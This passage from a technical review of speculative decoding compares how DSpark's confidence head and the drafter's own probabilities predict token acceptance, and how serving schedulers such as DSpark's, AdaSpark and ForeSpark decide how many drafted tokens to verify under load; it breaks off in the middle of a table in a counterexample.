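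Greedy labels are less suitable for sampling. The copying drafter puts all its probability on one token, x, so under sampling the target model accepts x with probability p(x). If p(x) is 0.9, the greedy label is 1, but the target model would reject x 10% of the time. The regression's estimates for long copies are therefore probably too high at higher temperatures.

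## Does the head predict acceptance better than the drafter's own probabilities?

The drafter already assigns a probability to every token it proposes, so a confidence head has to predict acceptance better than this probability, which is available without extra computation. *TreeSpark* found that on draft trees under greedy decoding, the drafter's probability predicted acceptance much better than DSpark's head did, and combining the two helped very little. But DSpark's head was trained for single chains of tokens under sampling, where the case for a head is stronger, at least in theory.

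### Certainty and acceptance are different quantities

Suppose 1,000 tokens could equally well come next, and both models give each of them a probability of 0.001. The drafter is very uncertain, but p(x)/q(x) is 1 for every token, so under sampling the target model accepts whatever the drafter draws. Conversely, if the drafter gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the target model gives it 0.5, the target model accepts it only about half the time.

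Acceptance under sampling depends on how well the two models agree, and q describes only one of them. A low top probability can mean that the text is open-ended, or that the target model strongly favors one token and the drafter can't tell which. Suppose the drafter splits its probability evenly between two tokens in both situations:

| Target model's distribution | Acceptance under sampling | Acceptance under greedy decoding |
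|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.49) or (0.49, 0.51), equally often | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| (0.99, 0.01) or (0.01, 0.99), equally often | 0.51 | 0.5 |

Under greedy decoding, the drafter's probability of 0.5 is the right forecast in both rows. Under sampling, it is nearly right in the bottom row and far too low in the top one. No adjustment of q could correct the forecast in both rows, because q is the same in each. A head could do better if the drafter's internal state differs between the two.

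If the drafter's probabilities q equal the target model's probabilities p on average, a high top probability ensures a high average overlap. The smaller of two probabilities is never less than their product, so the overlap is at least Σ p(x)q(x), which averages Σ q(x)². The average overlap is therefore at least 0.98 when the drafter's top probability is 0.99, and at least 0.81 when it is 0.9. When the top probability is 0.3, the lower bound may be little more than 0.09, although the overlap could still be 1. A head can therefore improve the prediction most where the drafter is unsure.

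### Why raw probabilities work well under greedy decoding

A drafter trained with cross-entropy on the target model's greedy outputs learns to predict the target model's top choice, which is the token that greedy decoding accepts. The drafter's ideal probability for a token is therefore the token's acceptance probability, given the drafter's inputs.

If the target model generated the training text by sampling, the drafter learns the target model's average probabilities, which can underestimate the chance of acceptance under greedy decoding. For example, if the target model gives its top token a probability of 0.7, a drafter that copied the target model perfectly would also give it 0.7, but greedy decoding would accept that token every time.

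In measurements on several drafters, the acceptance rate closely matches the drafter's own probabilities. *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (Le, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for EAGLE-3.1, a one-layer drafter that generates one token at a time, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 target. The target accepted 95.6% of drafted tokens when the drafter's top probability was at least 0.9, 52% when it was between 0.5 and 0.6, and 7% in the lowest probability group.

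In *D²SD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for DFlash. On grade-school mathematics, the acceptance rate closely followed DFlash's top probability, slightly exceeding it when that probability was high. Training on sampled text could produce that small excess. In *Faster Speculative Decoding via Effective Draft Decoder with Pruned Candidate Tree*, Zheng and Wang (2025) trained a one-layer drafter for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and measured an ECE of 0.019 on a chat benchmark under greedy decoding. DSpark's head had a higher raw ECE, but the test conditions were too different for a fair comparison.

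Zhang and colleagues also use these probabilities in D²SD to pick the positions where the first rejection is most likely, and a second drafter rewrites the rest of the block from each one. If the first three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the chances that the first rejection falls on each of them are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.216. With four rewrites per block, tokens gained per target-model pass on the mathematics problems rose from 6.96 to 9.21. Taking four extra samples from the original drafter instead gave only 7.33. The second drafter is a separately trained model, so the gain isn't all due to choosing the right positions.

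#### What the probability leaves out

Le and colleagues also found the ambiguity described above among rejected tokens. In 17.0% of rejections, the drafter's probability was low while the target model gave its top token a probability of at least 0.9. In another 18.5%, the drafter's probability was equally low, but the target model's top probability was below 0.5.

They therefore trained a small gate on the drafter's internal state to decide where a second drafting pass might help. The gate relies on the same premise as a confidence head, that the internal state contains information that the top probability doesn't. The full method increased accepted length by 5.3% to 10.2% on average, but that gain includes the benefit of the extra passes, so it doesn't show how well the gate predicts.

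An, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *PARD-2* that acceptance in tests with Llama 3.1 also rose strongly with the target model's own confidence. That confidence isn't known until the target model runs, so they use it only to weight the drafter's training. A head that could estimate it in advance would add information that q lacks.

### TreeSpark's comparison on draft trees

*TreeSpark* tested the head and the drafter's probability on the same candidates. The test used DSpark with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 target, greedy decoding and 48 prompts from six benchmarks. Each tree had up to 28 candidate tokens, with up to eight alternatives after the same parent. One pass of the target model gives its top choice after each candidate's path, so every candidate can be labeled, including those that follow a rejected token. This produced the 34,216 labeled candidates mentioned earlier.

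| Predictor | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| DSpark's confidence head | 0.699 | 0.260 |
| Drafter's probability for the candidate | 0.883 | 0.131 |

The head assigns the same score to all alternatives after the same parent, but under greedy decoding at most one of them can be accepted. If eight alternatives each score 0.9, for example, their acceptance rate can't exceed 1/8. Rescaling the scores with a fitted logistic curve reduced the ECE to 0.070 on held-out prompts, but the AUC was still only 0.702 because rescaling can't separate tied candidates.

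The drafter's probability does distinguish the alternatives, so combining it with the head's estimate of how easy the position is could still improve predictions. *TreeSpark* fitted a logistic regression that used both. Adding the head raised the AUC by 0.0004, and the head's fitted weight was only 0.01.

The regression may have hidden the head's contribution because it gives the head's score a single weight for all candidates. At an easy position, the drafter's first choice is more likely to be accepted, and each alternative is therefore less likely to be. The head's score should count in favor of the first choice and against the others. With a single weight, these effects can cancel out and leave the weight near zero, even if the score helps predict whether the first choice will be accepted.

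*TreeSpark* also tried using the head to help choose which branches to grow. Under greedy decoding, this added 0.03 to 0.06 tokens per target-model pass. At temperature 1, with 56 candidates per tree, it reduced the tokens per pass from 5.39 to 5.29 and the speedup from 1.92 to 1.45. The drop in tokens is too small to explain that much lost speed, so most of the slowdown was probably overhead in the test software. The final system uses only the drafter's probability to choose branches.

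### Correcting the drafter's probability

The drafter's probabilities were too high on average, as noted earlier. *TreeSpark* corrects them with two fitted numbers:

estimated acceptance = σ(0.67 · logit(q) − 0.46)

| Drafter's probability | Estimated acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 |

The correction lowers probabilities above about 0.2 and raises those below. On candidates whose predecessors had all passed, the uncorrected probabilities were already fairly good, with an ECE of 0.042 and an AUC of 0.948, and the correction reduced the ECE to the 0.0105 reported earlier. Much of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from branches that had already failed. Zheng and Wang's low ECE also excludes tokens after the first rejection.

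One fit worked for all six benchmarks, with an ECE between 0.019 and 0.035 on each. When *TreeSpark* left a benchmark out of the fitting, the ECE on it was at most 0.040. The fit depended more on the target model than on the benchmark. The slope, 0.67 in the formula above, was 0.72 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.79 for the 14-billion-parameter one, so each pair of models needs its own fit.

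The correction matters little if the system only ranks candidates. With the tree size fixed, ordering branches by corrected instead of raw probabilities added 0.03 to 0.04 tokens per target-model pass. The correction matters more when the system uses a probability threshold to decide when to stop growing the tree. In that case, fitting the correction without candidates on failed branches gained 0.14 to 0.43 tokens per pass over fitting it with them.

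#### Why DSpark's probabilities may run high

DSpark's drafting loss may cause some of the remaining overconfidence. Suppose the drafter gets the same inputs in a set of cases, but the target model assigns probability 1 to token a in 70% of them and to token b in the other 30%. Cross-entropy alone would train the drafter to set q(a), its probability for token a, to 0.7, which is also how often token a would be accepted. The average L1 distance is 1.4 − 0.8q(a), which is lowest at q(a) = 1. With DSpark's weights of 0.1 on cross-entropy and 0.9 on the L1 distance, the combined loss is lowest when q(a) is about 0.96.

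This overconfidence helps drafting by raising the average overlap from 0.58 to 0.68. But it makes q a poor forecast and breaks the earlier guarantee, which assumed that the drafter's probabilities were right on average. Under that guarantee, a top probability of 0.96 would mean an overlap of at least 0.92. A head trained on the overlap would learn the true value of 0.68, so a learned estimate has more to correct with this kind of drafter, although two fitted numbers may be enough to correct it. This explanation comes from the loss function alone, and testing it would require training the same drafter with different losses.

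#### Which probability to use

In DSpark, the drafter's probability could come from the backbone's distribution before or after the Markov head adjusts it. *TreeSpark* uses the adjusted distribution. *Wavefront* (2026) reports that, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 target and blocks of 15 tokens, the Markov head replaced the backbone's top choice at 61% to 64% of positions. Even where the backbone gave its top choice a probability of at least 0.9, the head replaced it 31% to 36% of the time.

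A system that used the backbone's top probability as its confidence would therefore often measure certainty about a token the drafter never proposed. The confidence head has the same problem, because its main input is the backbone's internal state, and only the previous token's embedding indicates how the Markov head will change the distribution.

### Do the tree results apply to single chains?

A chain has one candidate per position, so the head's inability to separate alternatives doesn't cause ties. Cheng and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.81 to 0.90 for DSpark on chains, much higher than the 0.699 on trees. However, DSpark's evaluation used sampling at temperature 1, while *TreeSpark* used greedy decoding. DSpark's figure may also be for prefix survival rather than single positions, and survival is partly predictable from position alone because it can only fall along a block.

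The 0.699 therefore probably understates how well the head performs its intended task. But this doesn't show that the head beats the drafter's probability on chains, because the probability's 0.883 also comes from trees, where the many implausible alternatives raise its score. Keeping only the drafter's first choice at each position would make the comparison fairer for greedy decoding, and *TreeSpark*'s labels already contain the data needed.

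*TreeSpark* suggests training a new head that receives the candidate token. Such a head could distinguish between alternative candidates on trees while still using the internal state. The gain would probably be smaller on chains, especially under greedy decoding, where the candidate is always the drafter's top choice.

### AdaSpark combines the two

Liu and colleagues built an acceptance model for AdaSpark that learns while the system is serving users. Its inputs are the head's score and the probability of the drafter's first choice divided by the total probability of the drafter's top eight candidates.

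When the head score and the share disagree, the share predicts acceptance better. On a 2.6-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI, first choices with a head score of 0.34 and a share of 0.94 were accepted 75% of the time, compared with 40% for those with a head score of 0.70 and a share of 0.43.

The model treats the candidates after the same parent as competing outcomes, with one more outcome for when none is accepted. Before training, it reproduces the head's score for the first choice. If the head gives 0.8 and no candidates are copied from earlier text, the first choice gets 0.8, the other candidates share 0.1 according to their probabilities, and the "none" outcome gets 0.1. The model then learns separate weights for first choices and alternatives, which avoids the cancellation that may have affected *TreeSpark*'s regression. It also adjusts for context length, depth in the block and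 the individual request.

After each round, the target model's output shows which candidate, if any, correctly followed each accepted token. AdaSpark uses these results to train its fitted model, including on candidates it didn't send for verification. It also keeps computing the head-based estimate and returns to it whenever the fitted model's recent log loss is worse.

Liu and colleagues tested the model under greedy decoding on four targets. Each estimate was scored on a round's results before learning from them:

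| Target model | Log loss, head-based | Log loss, fitted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 0.1410 | 0.1238 | −12.2% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B (mixture of experts) | 0.1520 | 0.1360 | −10.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1644 | 0.1400 | −14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1572 | 0.1336 | −15.0% |

The fitted model had the lower log loss on every request after the first, a total of 365 across the four targets. This doesn't measure how much the drafter's probabilities add to the head, because the head-based estimate already uses them to score the alternatives and has its own adjustment for each request. The fitted model also uses extra information about copied text and is fitted to greedy outcomes, while DSpark trained its head for sampling. Running the same model once without the head and once without the share would show what each contributes.

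Adding the fitted model and the copied candidates made decoding only 3.4% faster on the 2.6-billion-parameter model and 1.8% faster on the mixture-of-experts model. Liu and colleagues added both at once because the fitted model also scores the copied candidates, so these figures don't separate their effects.

#### Errors at both ends

Averaged over all rounds, AdaSpark's model predicted the number of tokens the target model would accept to within 3% on every target. But the average was this accurate partly because opposite errors offset each other: the model's predictions were too low for the trees it ranked least promising and too high for those it ranked most promising. The head-based estimate had the same problem. Noisy forecasts tend to err this way because many of the highest ones are high partly by chance.

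These errors matter in deciding whether a larger tree is worth verifying. With about 1,600 tokens of context, expanding the tree from 8 to 16 rows on the 2.6-billion-parameter model gained 1.69 times as many tokens as predicted, but with about 8,400 it gained 0.885 times as many. AdaSpark therefore learns a further correction, which varies with context length, for the value of the extra rows.

### Testing the head on chains under sampling

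*TreeSpark* and AdaSpark both took their labels from greedy decoding, so neither comparison covers the conditions DSpark's head was trained for. Under sampling, it is uncertain whether tokens with a higher drafter probability are even more likely to be accepted. In the three-token example from the earlier sections, the drafter's least likely token is the only one the target model always accepts.

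A direct test would draft chains at temperature 1, verify every block in full and label each token with its acceptance ratio. It could then compare the log loss of four estimates: the head's score, the drafted token's probability after a two-parameter correction, the drafter's top probability after the same kind of correction, and a fitted combination of all three. Splitting the results by the drafter's top probability would show whether the head helps most where the drafter is unsure, as expected from the theory.

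The head could be the better choice for a chain scheduler even if the drafted token's probability predicted acceptance more accurately. Under sampling, the decision to verify a token must not depend on which token the drafter drew, so the scheduler can't use that token's probability. It can use the head's score, which is available before the draw. The drafter's top probability is also available then, so it is the relevant baseline for the head. *TreeSpark* similarly decides whether to add a candidate before drawing it, based on the most probable unused token.

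## How do the scores decide how many tokens to draft and verify?

A confidence score is useful only when the system weighs it against the time one more token would take. For a single user with a token-by-token drafter, most of that time is spent drafting, and a fixed confidence cutoff works reasonably well. On a server with hundreds of users, the time added by checking a token changes with the load, so the cutoff has to change too.

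### Stopping one draft

Huang and colleagues derived the stopping rule for SpecDec++ from a simple count. Every drafter pass produces one token and so does every target-model pass, and each of those tokens ends up either in the answer or discarded. With their measured times of 0.0234 seconds per drafter pass and 0.112 per target pass, an answer of N tokens takes

0.0234 × N + 0.0234 × (discarded tokens) + 0.0886 × (target-model passes)

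seconds, where 0.0886 is the difference between the two times. No stopping rule can change the N term. Longer drafts reduce the number of target-model passes but increase the number of discarded tokens, and one target-model pass costs as much as 3.8 discarded tokens.

After each drafted token, the system can stop and verify or continue. If the target model is going to reject a token already in the draft, everything drafted after it is wasted, so continuing costs at least another 0.0234 seconds. If it is going to accept them all, stopping now may cost an extra target-model pass, or 0.0886 seconds. Huang and colleagues proved that stopping has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of at least one rejection so far reaches

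(0.0886 + Δ) / (0.112 + Δ).

Δ bounds how much greater the loss over the rest of the answer could be after stopping than after continuing. Setting Δ to zero for illustration gives a threshold of 0.79. At that threshold the two expected losses balance, because 0.79 × 0.0234 is about equal to 0.21 × 0.0886.

The value of Δ is unknown, and Huang and colleagues say it is hard to analyze or estimate. They offer a simple bound, the time it takes to generate a whole answer. If that is 5 seconds, the threshold rises to 0.995 and the rule would hardly ever stop a draft. The theorem guarantees that stopping is better above the threshold, but stopping may also be better below it.

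The thresholds that worked best were much lower, usually 0.3 for heads trained with equal weights. A rough calculation suggests why. SpecDec++ produced 18.88 tokens per second on Alpaca, so in the 0.0234 seconds it takes to draft another token, it would produce 0.44 tokens at its average speed. Another token is therefore worth drafting only if its survival probability is above 0.44. SpecDec++ makes this decision before it has scored the latest drafted token, so the next token's survival probability is the running estimate multiplied by the acceptance probabilities of both tokens. If both are 0.84, which is about how often the two models' top choices agreed on Alpaca, the running estimate has to be above 0.63, so drafting should stop when the risk of a rejection reaches 0.37. Of the thresholds that Huang and colleagues tried, 0.3 is the closest.

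Liu and colleagues use the same principle in AdaSpark to decide how many tokens to verify. They count each extra millisecond as a loss of the tokens the system would normally produce in that time. They prove that this approach minimizes total decoding time under simplifying assumptions, including that one round's choice doesn't affect the next.

The results for SpecDec++ date from 2024 and use the two Llama 2 models described earlier. Speedups are relative to the target model alone:

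| Test set | Best fixed draft length | SpecDec++ | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.90 | 2.04 | 7.2% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 2.07 | 2.26 | 9.4% |
| Coding problems | 2.00 | 2.23 | 11.1% |

Huang and colleagues calculated these speeds from the number of passes and the average time per pass, and the results were within 6.2% of the measured speeds on every prompt. The gain probably doesn't depend on the exact times, because SpecDec++ reduced both discarded tokens and target-model passes. The comparison slightly favors SpecDec++, though, because they chose the best of 100 combinations of head and threshold but only the best of seven fixed lengths.

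These gains may not carry over to newer drafters. The Llama 2 drafter's pass took a fifth as long as the target model's, so stopping early saved a lot of time. A small one-layer drafter wastes much less time when it drafts too many tokens.

### Stopping a tree

Sun and colleagues applied the idea to EAGLE-2, which uses a small drafter to build trees of candidates. Their acceptance head estimates the rejection risk along each branch, and drafting stops for the whole tree as soon as any branch exceeds a threshold. They derive the threshold from a cost model in which drafting continues only while

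drafting time + risk × cost of a rejection < verification time.

This treats continuing to draft as a way to avoid the work of verification, although a longer draft still has to be verified later. The experiments used thresholds of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96, with a maximum depth of five to seven tokens. Such high thresholds make sense for a tree because at most one of several alternatives at the same position can end up in the output. Most branches are therefore likely to fail, and a threshold of 0.3 would stop drafting almost immediately.

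The gains over EAGLE-2 were small. The table shows speedups over ordinary decoding, averaged over four tasks:

| Target model | Greedy: EAGLE-2 | Greedy: with the head | Temperature 1: EAGLE-2 | Temperature 1: with the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2.44 | 2.47 | 2.19 | 2.22 |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.68 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.41 | 2.42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.59 | 2.59 |

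The improvement is about 1% on the Vicuna models and close to zero on Llama 2. The published average for Llama 2 7B under greedy decoding is 2.755, but this is probably a misprint, because it is identical to the 13B figure and the four task results average 2.51. Accepted length usually fell slightly, for example from 4.41 to 4.11 tokens on Llama 2 13B under greedy decoding. The head shortened the drafts, but the time saved only about made up for the lost tokens.

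### Sharing a busy server

SpecDec++ assumes that a target-model pass takes the same time however many tokens it checks. This is roughly true for one user but not for a busy server, which checks drafts from many requests in a single pass. Cheng and colleagues therefore designed DSpark's scheduler to maximize the output of the whole server. Each round works as follows:

1. The scheduler multiplies the confidence scores along each draft to estimate every token's prefix survival, S.
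2. It puts the drafted tokens from all requests into one list and sorts them by S.
3. It adds tokens from the top of the list one at a time. After each addition, it multiplies the expected number of output tokens by the number of passes per second the server can run at that batch size.
4. It stops when this product, the expected throughput, no longer rises.

The expected output is one guaranteed token per request plus the sum of S over the drafted tokens selected so far. S never increases along a draft, so the scheduler reaches a request's earlier tokens before its later ones. The passes per second come from a table that the server builds from measurements at startup.

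Suppose request A has confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and request B has 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each score by the ones before it gives survival estimates of 0.9, 0.72 and 0.504 for A, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 for B. A pass with no drafted tokens takes 20 milliseconds. Each drafted token adds 0.2 milliseconds when the server is quiet and 4 milliseconds when it is busy.

| Token added | Survival | Expected tokens per pass | Quiet: tokens per second | Busy: tokens per second |
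|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| A's first | 0.9 | 2.9 | 144 | 121 |
| A's second | 0.72 | 3.62 | 177 | 129 |
| B's first | 0.6 | 4.22 | 205 | **131.9** |
| A's third | 0.504 | 4.72 | 227 | 131.2 |
| B's second | 0.3 | 5.02 | 239 | 126 |
| B's third | 0.15 | 5.17 | **244** | 118 |

The quiet server verifies all six tokens, while the busy one verifies two from A and one from B. If the busy server always verified two tokens per request, it would also verify B's second token, and throughput would fall to about 126 tokens per second.

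This rule sets a threshold that changes with the load. Another token is worth verifying if its survival probability exceeds the expected number of tokens so far multiplied by the fractional increase in pass time. On the busy server, after three drafted tokens, the threshold is 4.22 × 4/32 = 0.53, so A's third token, at 0.504, falls just short. On the quiet server, the threshold for the last token is 0.05.

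### Why ranking is not enough

With a fixed threshold, the scores only need to rank tokens well, because a developer can adjust the threshold if the scores are consistently too high. DSpark's scheduler has no such threshold. It adds up the estimates and compares the total with measured times, so the actual values of the estimates matter.

Suppose the head in the example scores A's three tokens at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85 and B's at 0.75, 0.7 and 0.7, while the true probabilities stay the same. The survival estimates rank the six tokens in the same order as before, but the busy server now also verifies A's third token. The throughput calculated from these scores is 147 tokens per second, but the actual throughput is 131.2, when it could have been 131.9.

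The forecast is 12% too high, but the resulting wrong choice lowers throughput by only 0.5%. Throughput changes slowly around its peak, so one token too many does little harm. Some of the error also cancels, because inflated scores raise the expected total and therefore the cutoff. Errors that differ between requests are likely to do more damage. If the head overestimates only request B, B's tokens can displace tokens from request A that are more likely to be accepted, and changing the total number of tokens won't correct that.

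### What a strict threshold gives up

Cheng and colleagues also tested the head with fixed thresholds, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 target and leaving the scheduler out. As they raised the threshold, the share of verified tokens that the target model accepted rose:

| Workload | No threshold | Highest reported acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 45.7% | 95.7% |
| Mathematics | 76.9% | 92.5% |
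| Code | 67.6% | 92.0% |

These results confirm that the head can identify tokens that are likely to be rejected, but a high acceptance rate isn't a goal in itself. The paper's rate includes the target model's own token, which is always kept, so verifying no drafted tokens would give a rate of 100%.

In the chat results, the threshold raised the share of tokens kept from 45.7% to 95.7%. Without it, an average round kept about 3.7 of eight tokens (seven drafted and one from the target model) and rejected 4.3. With it, a round that still kept 3.7 tokens would reject fewer than 0.2. But the average round kept fewer than 3.7 if the threshold removed any tokens that the target model would have accepted, and Cheng and colleagues don't say in their discussion how many were lost this way.

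The loss in tokens per round can be large. If every drafted token had a conditional acceptance probability of 0.9, verifying all seven would yield 5.7 tokens per round at an acceptance rate of 71%. Verifying only one would raise the rate to 95% but yield 1.9 tokens. Real drafts mix easy and hard stretches, so a good head would lose less, but some of the rise in acceptance would still come from skipping tokens that would have been accepted.

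SGLang's scheduler avoided most of this loss in the mixed test described earlier. LMSYS reported that the scheduler verified the full window of six tokens in about 55% of rounds on grade-school mathematics, but three or fewer in about 80% of rounds on poetry.

### The cost of a verification pass

The scheduler also needs accurate times for running each batch, and these don't rise smoothly with the number of tokens. Serving software usually runs prerecorded sequences of GPU operations, called CUDA graphs, for a fixed set of batch sizes. A batch of 121 tokens runs the recording for 128, so adding seven more tokens would take almost no extra time.

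Throughput can fall when the batch moves up to a larger recording and then recover as the batch fills it, so stopping at the first drop can mean stopping too early. DeepSeek's production scheduler therefore searches the whole list. It bases the total on scores from two rounds earlier to keep the output distribution intact.

vLLM, another open-source serving engine, uses two cost tables. One gives verification time by the number of tokens and the other gives drafting time by the number of requests. It fills them at startup by timing each batch size five times and taking the median, with a default context of 8,192 tokens. It also adjusts the measurements so that a larger batch never appears faster than a smaller one.

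A larger batch is sometimes faster to check. Liu and colleagues found that a 2.6-billion-parameter model checked 48 tokens 4.3% faster than 40 because the larger batch used a different GPU routine. They also found that the effect of checking more tokens varied widely between models. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, checking ten tokens took 1.48 times as long as checking eight. On a mixture-of-experts model, checking eight tokens took 1.64 times as long as checking two.

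AdaSpark learns these times while it serves one request at a time. On each of four target models, its speed was within half a percent of that of the best fixed number of tokens. The best number was 16 on one model and eight on the other three, and choosing 12 instead of eight made the two Qwen3 models 20% and 23% slower. AdaSpark was therefore no faster than a well-tuned fixed number, but it made the tuning unnecessary.

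### Results in production

DeepSeek replaced the drafter in its V4 service with DSpark two weeks after releasing the preview models. The earlier drafter, MTP-1, proposed one token per round, because longer fixed drafts reduced total throughput when many users were active. DSpark proposes up to five and lets the scheduler choose how many to verify. Cheng and colleagues compared the two on live traffic:

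| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per user, at the same total throughput | 60% to 85% faster | 57% to 78% faster |
| Total throughput at a moderate speed per user | 51% higher (80 tokens per second) | 52% higher (35 tokens per second) |
| Total throughput at a high speed per user | 661% higher (120 tokens per second) | 406% higher (50 tokens per second) |

The figures in the bottom row are large because MTP-1 could barely reach those speeds, and when it did, it could serve very few users simultaneously. Cheng and colleagues treat the figures as evidence that DSpark can offer faster service, not as typical gains.

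The comparison combines a new drafter, longer drafts and the scheduler. It doesn't include DSpark with a fixed draft length, so it can't show how much the scheduler contributed. The measurements were also taken on traffic as it arrived, and the quoted gains come from curves fitted to them.

Other details suggest that the scheduler trimmed few tokens at normal loads. Cheng and colleagues say that batches usually stayed well below the size at which the GPU runs out of computing capacity. With fewer than about 200 simultaneous requests on V4-Flash, or 150 on V4-Pro, the scheduler verified about four to six tokens per request out of a maximum of six, including the one from the target model. Much of the gain at these loads probably came from longer and better drafts, while the scheduler made them safe to use by trimming them when traffic increased.

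### How much does scheduling add?

LMSYS compared scheduled trimming with full verification in SGLang on two texts, using the same DSpark drafter for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With one request, the two methods were equally fast because checking a few extra tokens took almost no time. Trimming became faster than full verification as the number of requests grew toward 256. Its advantage appeared at fewer requests and was larger on the text with lower acceptance, where there were more tokens to cut that would have been rejected. The setup also differed slightly between the two texts, so the size of that difference is uncertain. LMSYS describes the scheduler as a first version and its cost table as an approximation.

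vLLM tested adaptive verification on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 880 prompts at temperature 1 and between 1 and 256 simultaneous requests. On this model, the last token in a seven-token draft survived less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for the first. Adaptive verification performed like a long fixed draft at low load and a short one at high load, and it matched or beat the fixed lengths throughout. Its main benefit was that one setting worked at every load. By the published instructions, fixed drafts on this model needed at least five tokens, so the test says little about how a fixed draft of one or two would have performed on a busy server.

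Song and colleagues measured a larger effect on GLM5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. With the same drafting network, adaptive verification increased throughput by up to 1.56 times over a baseline that verified all 15 drafted tokens. Verifying all 15 is demanding under load, and a busy server would normally check far fewer.

They also tested a simpler method that needs no confidence scores. It measures in advance which draft length is fastest at each load, then uses that length for every request in the batch. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method outperformed DSpark at several loads, although the two used different drafters with similar accepted lengths. It probably did better because it produces shorter drafts, while DSpark always drafts 15 tokens and trims them afterwards.

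### When drafting becomes the expensive part

With 512 simultaneous requests on the same Qwen3 model, DSpark verified an average of 3.77 of its 15 drafted tokens. Drafting took up to 40% of the time per output token, even though the system never verified about three-quarters of the drafted tokens. At the heaviest load in a test that timed text generation but not prompt processing, DSpark took 1.41 times as long per token as the target model alone, and no method that used a drafter matched the target model's throughput.

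DSpark's scheduler can't prevent this loss because it runs after drafting, and its formula treats drafting time as fixed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that drafting time can't be recovered when the target model accepts little of the draft. Song and colleagues' system, ForeSpark, uses the estimator described earlier to predict acceptance before drafting. Its scheduler then chooses a draft length for each request and a total number of tokens to verify, accounting for both drafting and verification time.

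Choosing how many tokens to draft and how many to verify together is harder than sorting one list, because a longer draft can change its own earlier tokens. Suppose drafts of one, two and three tokens are expected to yield 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5 accepted tokens. The second token adds only 0.2, so a scheduler that adds tokens one by one might stop before reaching the third, which adds 0.7. ForeSpark splits the combined gain of 0.9 evenly, so the second and third tokens are each valued at 0.45. The values then never rise along a draft, so sorting one list works again. With 192 requests, scheduling this way took 88 microseconds, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for an exhaustive search, and the chosen schedules were within 0.01% of the best on average.

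At the largest batch sizes, ForeSpark drafted 2 to 5 tokens per request instead of 15, depending on the model. On GLM5.3-Flash, these shorter drafts raised throughput to as much as 1.17 times that of adaptive verification alone. At the same speed per user, ForeSpark's throughput was up to 1.77 times DSpark's, with the largest gain on Qwen3. The advantage disappeared with a single request, where a full draft is usually best and ForeSpark ranged from 4% slower to 15% faster than DSpark.

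### Does calibration make the scheduler faster?

No published test seems to compare raw and calibrated scores in DSpark's scheduler on the same traffic. Cheng and colleagues argue that raw scores would distort the throughput estimate, and they show that Sequential Temperature Scaling makes the scores more accurate, but they don't measure how calibration affects speed. The SGLang and vLLM tests don't measure this either, because they compare adaptive with fixed verification.

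The closest evidence is indirect. In the results described earlier, better estimates for copied drafts raised throughput only slightly. *TreeSpark* gained more from calibration when the scores decided the size of a tree than when they only ranked its branches, which fits the distinction between ranking and magnitude.

Song and colleagues calibrated both DSpark and ForeSpark on Alpaca under greedy decoding and kept the same calibration for tests at temperature 1. ForeSpark still reached up to 1.39 times the throughput of the strongest alternative at that temperature, so a scheduler can evidently work well with imperfect calibration. But they found that ForeSpark's estimates were too cautious compared with an oracle that knew how many tokens of each draft the target model would accept, which they attribute partly to calibrating on a different workload.

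A direct test would need only one trained drafter. The test would serve the same requests with raw scores, calibrated scores and the best fixed length for each load, and compare total throughput at the same speed per user. The two-request example suggests the difference could be small when errors are consistent and the time per pass rises smoothly as tokens are added. It could be larger near a point where that time jumps, because a slightly inflated estimate might push the whole batch into a slower pass.

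## Can acting on the scores change what the model writes?

A wrong confidence score normally slows decoding without making the output wrong, because the target model still checks every drafted token that reaches the output. If the head scored every token 0, the system would verify nothing and fall back to ordinary decoding, while if it scored every token 1, the target model would check whole blocks and reject the bad tokens as usual. The scores can still change the text in one way, by making the choice of which positions to verify depend on the tokens the drafter drew there.

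Cutting a draft short does not by itself change the output distribution. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) gives a short proof that the next token after any committed text follows the target model's distribution p, whether that token is an accepted draft token, a replacement for a rejected one, or the extra token that the target model draws after the last accepted one. A shorter draft only makes that extra draw happen sooner.

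### The no-peeking condition

The proof assumes that the drafted token x at a verified position follows q. The ratio rule corrects for how often the drafter proposes x. If the scheduler submits the position for only some values of x, the submitted tokens no longer follow q, and the rule corrects for the wrong frequencies.

Whether the scheduler submits a position must therefore not depend on the token drawn there. Cheng and colleagues call this the non-anticipating property. The decision may depend on earlier tokens in the draft, on other requests and on the server's load.

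A scheduler that reads all of DSpark's confidence scores before choosing which positions to send to the target model can violate this condition, even though the head doesn't receive the token it scores. The score at position 2 depends on the token at position 1, so that token can influence whether position 1 is sent to the target model.

### DSpark's counterexample

Cheng and colleagues show the damage in an example with one request, a two-token draft and a vocabulary of A and B. At the first position, p = (0.7, 0.3) and q = (0.5, 0.5), so the overlap is 0.8, which the head predicts exactly. The server runs 1 pass per unit of time with no drafted tokens, 0.5 with one and 0.45 with two.

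The expected throughput is 1 × 1 = 1.0 with no drafted tokens and 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 with one. With two, it depends on which token the drafter drew first:

| First token | Second score | Second token's survival | Throughput with two drafted tokens | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
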